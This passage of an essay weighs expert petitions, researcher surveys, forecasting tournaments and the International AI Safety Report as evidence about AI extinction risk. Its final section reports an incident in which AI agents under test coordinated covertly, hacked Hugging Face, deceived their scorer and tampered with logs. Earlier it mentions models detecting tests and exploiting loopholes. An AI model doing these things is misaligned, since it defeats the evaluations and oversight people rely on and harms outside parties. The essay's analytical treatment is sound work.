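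Later evidence partly contradicted each list. The memorandum's signers wrote that there was no evidence of lasting immunity after infection, but later studies found that infection gave strong protection against severe illness for at least ten months. It protected much less well against catching new variants, so the lasting herd immunity the declaration's signers hoped for never arrived. The declaration's signers had also warned that keeping restrictions in place until there was a vaccine would cause irreparable damage. Five weeks later, Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked, which made delaying infections much more worthwhile.

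The lists also differed on questions of value, such as how much schooling children should lose to protect their grandparents. A reader who saw both in October 2020 could infer that qualified people disagreed, and that anyone who called either position the scientific consensus was exaggerating. To learn more, she had to examine particular claims, such as whether anyone could protect old people who lived with their families.

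### The BCS letter

The AI dispute also has an opposing list. On 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement, BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT, began collecting signatures for a letter, which it published in July. BCS reported more than 1,370 signatories. They begin by stating that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and predicting that it will be "a transformative force for good" if people make the right decisions about developing and using it. They then ask Britain to lead in setting professional standards.

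BCS's *The future of AI* names only a selection of the 1,374 people who had signed by 14 July. The published names include the philosopher Luciano Floridi, several professors of AI, such as Alan Bundy and Austin Tate of Edinburgh, a professor of immersive art, and someone from a bank. Most of the signers were based in the UK, as Taylor (2023) noted in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* described all the signers as experts, but readers can't check this without the full list.

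Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed that "the tech community doesn't believe" AI will end in a nightmare. This is a claim about how common a view is, and the letter's signatures support it no better than the other side's signatures would support the opposite claim. BCS has around 70,000 members, so even if every signer was a member, 98% of the membership didn't sign.

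It is also unclear from the signatures what the signers believed. According to BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, people who added their names were agreeing that the UK could help lead on international standards. Someone who cared mostly about professional standards might have paid little attention to the letter's opening words. Bruce Schneier similarly missed the word "extinction" in the statement he signed, so he could have signed both texts without changing his mind.

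Someone who puts the risk at 1% could perhaps sign both statements. She might think a 1% chance of extinction should be a global priority and also say that AI is not an existential threat, just as people call an operation safe when one patient in a hundred dies. So the two lists may contain people with the same estimate.

The BCS letter had more than four times as many signatures as the extinction statement in 2023, but none of its signatories was as distinguished in AI as Hinton or Bengio, who signed the extinction statement. Advocates who think eminence should decide have to explain why Lenard's Nobel Prize didn't count against relativity, and critics who prefer numbers have to accept the 31,810 signatures on the pause letter.

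Even if the field had 20,000 AI researchers and included every signer of both lists, 7% would have signed the BCS letter and 1.5% the extinction statement. More than 90% would have signed neither, so the division of opinion in the field could be almost anything. Together, the two lists show only that some informed people think the risk is serious and others think it isn't.

### How climate scientists showed that they agreed

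Researchers answered the Oregon Petition's 32,000 names by examining published papers rather than by collecting as many names of their own. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes reported on 928 abstracts of papers about "global climate change" from 1993 to 2003. Three quarters explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were causing most of the recent warming, a quarter took no position, and none disagreed.

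John Cook and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in 2013, with 11,944 abstracts. They found that 66.4% took no position on the cause of warming, 32.6% endorsed a human cause, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The well-known figure of 97% is the share endorsing a human cause once the papers with no position are left out. Critics objected that this excluded two thirds of the papers, and that the raters were volunteers from a website that argues against climate sceptics. But Cook's team also asked the papers' authors to rate their own work. About 1,200 replied, and the result was again 97%.

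Oreskes and Cook set their search terms first and counted all the results, including any dissent, whereas a signature list leaves out people who disagree.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) goes further and assesses the evidence. Its authors review thousands of papers, answer comments from outside reviewers, and state how confident they are in each finding. In 2001 they called it "likely", meaning a probability above 66%, that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. They raised the probability that humans were mainly responsible to above 90% in 2007 and above 95% in 2013, and in 2021 they called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Readers can see how the panel's confidence grew with the evidence, which they can't do with a list from May 2023. The nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report.

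Counting papers would work less well for extinction from AI than for climate change. Climate papers usually report measurements or test models against them, so agreement among thousands of papers reflects a lot of separate evidence. Most papers on AI extinction contain arguments about systems that nobody has built yet. Counting them would mostly show which arguments researchers find convincing, and many of the papers are by people who were already worried.

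### What separated the informative lists

The number of signers didn't distinguish good lists from bad ones. Eleven people signed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, and more than 31,000 signed the Oregon Petition. Relevant expertise was a better guide. Very few specialists in the subject signed the lists against relativity, climate science and evolution, though plenty signed the two COVID-19 lists, which both still contained mistakes.

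The best sign of a petition's reliability was whether its signers made specific factual claims and had evidence that other people could check. The signers of Pauling's petition did, so researchers could confirm some of the claims and doubt others. Knowing the size of the group the signers came from would also have helped, but among the petitions only Project Steve came close to providing that number.

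| List | Relevant expertise | Names a reader can check | Factual claim in the text | Evidence offered | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Mixed | Partly, after early fakes | Several, mostly broad | Some references to research | None |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Strong among the AI scientists | Yes | Only the implied one that a risk exists | None | None |
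| BCS letter (July 2023) | Mixed | Only selected names | AI is not an existential threat | None | About 70,000 members, if only members signed |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Mostly members of the public | Only the prominent ones | None in the sentence signed | None | None |
| Cybersecurity letter (October 2026) | Strong | Yes, with title and institution | AI models broke out of test environments | Incidents that others can investigate | None |

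The cybersecurity letter is the strongest of these because its signers based it on events that had already happened. The extinction statement has more prominent signers, but it doesn't give the evidence a reader would need to test their beliefs.

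## What surveys, forecasts and observed behaviour add

A survey can include researchers who aren't worried as well as those who are, so it can test the prevalence claim, which a signature list can't. AI Impacts ran the best-known survey in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. It wrote to everyone it could find who had published in the previous year at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

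### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then assigned probabilities, totalling 100%, to five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also got one of three randomly chosen questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

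| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run outcome is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

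On the first question, the mean is more than three times the median because some people gave very high numbers, which raise a mean but hardly affect a median. At least half of the 1,321 respondents answered 5% or less.

The second row looks inconsistent with the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability should be no higher than the total, yet its median is twice as high. Most of this gap arises because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median is 10% when 51% of a group answer 10% or more, but it drops to 5%, the next popular answer, when only 47% do. A difference of four percentage points, part of which could be chance, therefore doubled the median.

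Other changes of wording mattered much more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute found an even bigger effect among college graduates in 2023. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike.

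If AI researchers are that suggestible, their 5% estimate means very little. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, doubts that they are. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, published in October 2025, she wrote that someone who believed in a one-in-a-million risk would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also noted that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and presumably come across other small risks, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. Her defence is reasonable, but trying the "1 in X" format on AI researchers would be the quickest way to settle the matter.

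Whether the prevalence claim holds depends on the probability threshold an advocate chooses. Of those who replied, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, so "most" is fair at that threshold. At 10%, it is fair only on the loss-of-control question, and barely. Many of the same people were optimistic, as 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Still, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority. Chris Manning's "large, quiet majority" may well exist, but many of its members evidently put the risk well above zero.

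### The 85% who did not reply

Most of the researchers who were emailed the survey didn't respond. Of those who did, 38% gave a chance of 10% or more to an extremely bad outcome. The share among everyone emailed would be 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have given that answer, and 91% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is realistic, but a critic can fairly ask what the nonrespondents think. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who weren't worried had been less likely to open the survey.

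Grace has several replies. The invitation said that the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, which should have attracted some who had no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit because it asked about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm.

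That reply rules out one kind of bias, in which worried campaigners answer the survey in large numbers. Sceptics who disapprove of such questions may still have declined to take part, as Thomas Dietterich did after reading them. In 2024, AI Impacts invited people who didn't want to take part to explain why. Only twelve gave a reason, and two of them mentioned harm they expected from this kind of research. There was also bias in the other direction, because researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates tended to give higher estimates of the risk but replied less often than average.

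Critics also distrust the people who ran the survey. Scientific American linked Grace to effective altruism, and she admitted that this criticism was "probably hard to head off". Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on risks from AI, paid for the survey. But AI Impacts published all its questions and the anonymised answers, so critics can check them for bias.

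Grace points out that the results don't give a separate figure for extinction. She asked about extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" together because she cared about both. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. An advocate who says "AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%" therefore claims more than respondents did.

### Newer surveys

Respondents to the 2023 survey answered before most of today's AI systems existed. The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported that the share who gave 10% or more fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement came out between those two surveys, so there is no sign that the lists made researchers more worried.

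AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but has been slow to publish the results. In July 2025, Grace wrote under *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) that they "should be out soon", and in October they were still "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers to represent human experts. It put the first question in the table to 241 language models from 33 developers. Such models learn from what people write, including the surveys and statements on this subject, so their 10% can't count as another expert opinion.

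Even with other surveys of researchers, nobody has shown what the field thinks in 2026. The 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was about 50% larger than the 2023 survey, but Grace, who is comparing a rival survey with her own work, puts its response rate at 4%. Older surveys asked somewhat different questions. In 2019, 524 machine learning researchers gave an extremely bad outcome a median probability of 2%. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. All these figures are above zero and below the best-known signers' estimates.

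### Does knowledge cause worry?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Of those who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well. This raises the question of whether the 2023 figures would change if researchers read more about AI safety.

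Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research rather than disagreement with it. The link could also run the other way, with worried people seeking out the research. He acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond.

The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. About ten of his 111 respondents were professional safety researchers. They knew the concepts and nearly all rejected that belief, so they alone could have produced much of the correlation.

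Field ran a small experiment that could separate the two explanations. He randomly assigned respondents to read a passage by Stuart Russell, one of two other warnings, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. That counts against his own explanation, though people learn little from a few minutes of reading and only 87 respondents reached that part of the survey.

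The evidence from the Harvard audience is mixed. Newcomers to the subject were the most likely to raise their estimates, which suggests that hearing the arguments causes worry. But Kestin and Soares found that familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk, and that the more familiar people gave lower estimates afterwards. Probably both explanations are partly true, and neither makes much difference to a typical expert.

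### Superforecasters and experts

AI researchers have no special skill at prediction, so the Forecasting Research Institute brought in superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in large forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The institute recruited 80 of them and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held over four months in 2022, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The experts included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology.

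The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%, about eight times as much. Specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%. The groups were small, and the margin of error for the AI experts ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the true gap between superforecasters and AI experts could be quite different.

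The institute had designed the tournament to make people argue. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others in their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could win money for persuading others. Few changed their minds, and the gap remained at the end.

The institute tried again with 22 people, half of them sceptical and half worried, in a project it reported in 2024. They spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Much of the disagreement seemed to come from differences in general outlook. The sceptics thought that claims of drastic change need very strong evidence, while the worried group thought that a new, more capable kind of agent was already drastic enough. Both groups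 could name questions whose answers would change their minds. An important one was whether, by 2030, an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down.

People with good track records can study the same arguments as the experts, in good faith and at length, and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who cites the experts' 3% to support the probability claim has to explain why the superforecasters' 0.38% should count for less.

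The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, mostly asks about AI progress and its effects in the next few years. It began in June 2025, and experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute initially misdescribed one of the forecasts. It reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that this scenario best matched reality. An expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario could give the same answer as one who saw a 23% chance that everyone would choose it. Comments under *Introducing LEAP* (2025) show that the institute corrected the wording after critics complained.

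### A record on progress

People can check forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of extinction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most people, but he still guessed that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, would be 32% by the end of the year. AI models reached 94% in September.

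The tournament forecasters of 2022 had also underestimated AI progress. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that another group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly about right. Three quarters of that group put the chance of human-level AI leading to an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

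The people who worry about extinction could be right about the speed of AI progress and still be wrong about extinction, which depends on other questions too. Company leaders predicted progress fairly well, and some of them are very optimistic about where it leads. Richard Sutton expects machines to surpass humanity and isn't afraid. The institute found no relationship between the tournament participants' accuracy on questions that had already resolved and their estimates of extinction risk.

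The record gives anyone who thought the risk low only because capable AI was a century away a reason to raise their estimate. The superforecasters don't seem to have thought this, since in 2022 they gave about a 75% chance that AI with human-level general abilities would exist by 2100. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of the risk would have risen only from 0.38% to about 0.5%. They might raise it further because earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare, but their low estimate rested mostly on a belief that humanity would survive such systems.

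### Are these probabilities good enough for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore all such numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they describe three ways to estimate a probability. Forecasters can count similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, but no past event is similar enough to extinction by AI. They can also calculate from a well-tested theory, as an engineer does for a bridge, but nobody has such a theory of advanced AI. The third way is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

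They also argue that nobody can tell who is good at forecasting very rare events. In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate implied a 97% chance that humanity would survive to 2100, and the superforecasters' estimate implied 99.62%. If humanity does survive, the evidence from those 78 years will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.03. Nobody can observe even one extinction, and it would take a long series of comparable events to show which group was better.

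Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a contested guess about the risk of extinction doesn't provide one. They prefer measures that would be useful whether the risk is high or low.

Grace answers that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that leaves AI alone is betting that the danger is small, and in her view the estimates of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't think the estimates are reliable, and would rather people respond by investigating than by acting on the exact figures.

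Economists have tried to show that the exact probability of extinction matters less than it seems. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models an ideal planner who weighs the wealth that advanced AI could bring against the chance that it ends humanity. Across a wide range of assumptions, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might prefer not to build such AI if some risk remained. The planner would accept the risk only if extra wealth could keep making people better off without limit, and would still pay a lot for safety in that case.

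This is a good argument for the priority claim but less useful for choosing between policies. A planner who knows the cost of a safety programme also needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, which is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against an expensive ban justified by a probability estimate, and weakest against research funding, which their own test would probably allow.

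### An assessment that shows its reasoning

For each risk, the International AI Safety Report describes the mechanism, cites the evidence, and identifies what is still unknown. It contains no vote or average of guesses, and it doesn't recommend policies. Governments commissioned it after a summit in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026, and more than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel.

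They wrote that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also reported that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested and to find loopholes in the tests, so a test might miss a dangerous ability.

Readers don't have to take much of the report on trust. This matters because Bengio, who chairs it, has signed all four of the main lists, so a sceptic may suspect that it leans towards worry. A reader who doubts that models can recognise when they are being tested can look up the studies the report cites. Readers can also see which judgements to revisit when something new happens, as it did five months later.

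### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

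OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them used a message board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt wrote in his summary that within four hours they had a way to cheat on any of the exercises. They then spent days working together to trick the scoring system into accepting the results, and tried to tamper with logs. They seem to have mainly wanted a good score. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

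Readers still have to trust the investigators about what happened, but they can read excerpts of the agents' written reasoning and judge for themselves whether "pursuing a goal nobody intended" is a fair description. People worried about AI had long predicted that capable systems would pursue unintended goals, and this is a large example that actually happened.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* had serious limits, which LessWrong readers listed at length. OpenAI restricted the investigation to one week in July and could remove material from the report, though the investigators said it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cases they noted. They couldn't question the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it. They relied largely on another OpenAI model to review the transcripts, and that model had played a minor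 part in the incident. In one case, its summary didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively.

The exercises were also unusual. The agents had instructions to hack, and the investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. Better isolation would have prevented the break-in, so LeCun is partly right to blame such incidents on bad engineering. But that doesn't explain why hundreds of agents cooperated in deceiving the scorer once they had the chance. The incident is evidence against the view that future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own, which 37% of experts in Field's survey agreed with.

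The incident is much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nothing in the findings suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone or had the means to kill people. OpenAI was slow to notice, which is a bad sign for relying on companies to catch such behaviour early, but it could still switch the main model off. The sceptics and worriers of the 2024 project had wanted to know whether AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The incident doesn't show that AI systems can do all three.
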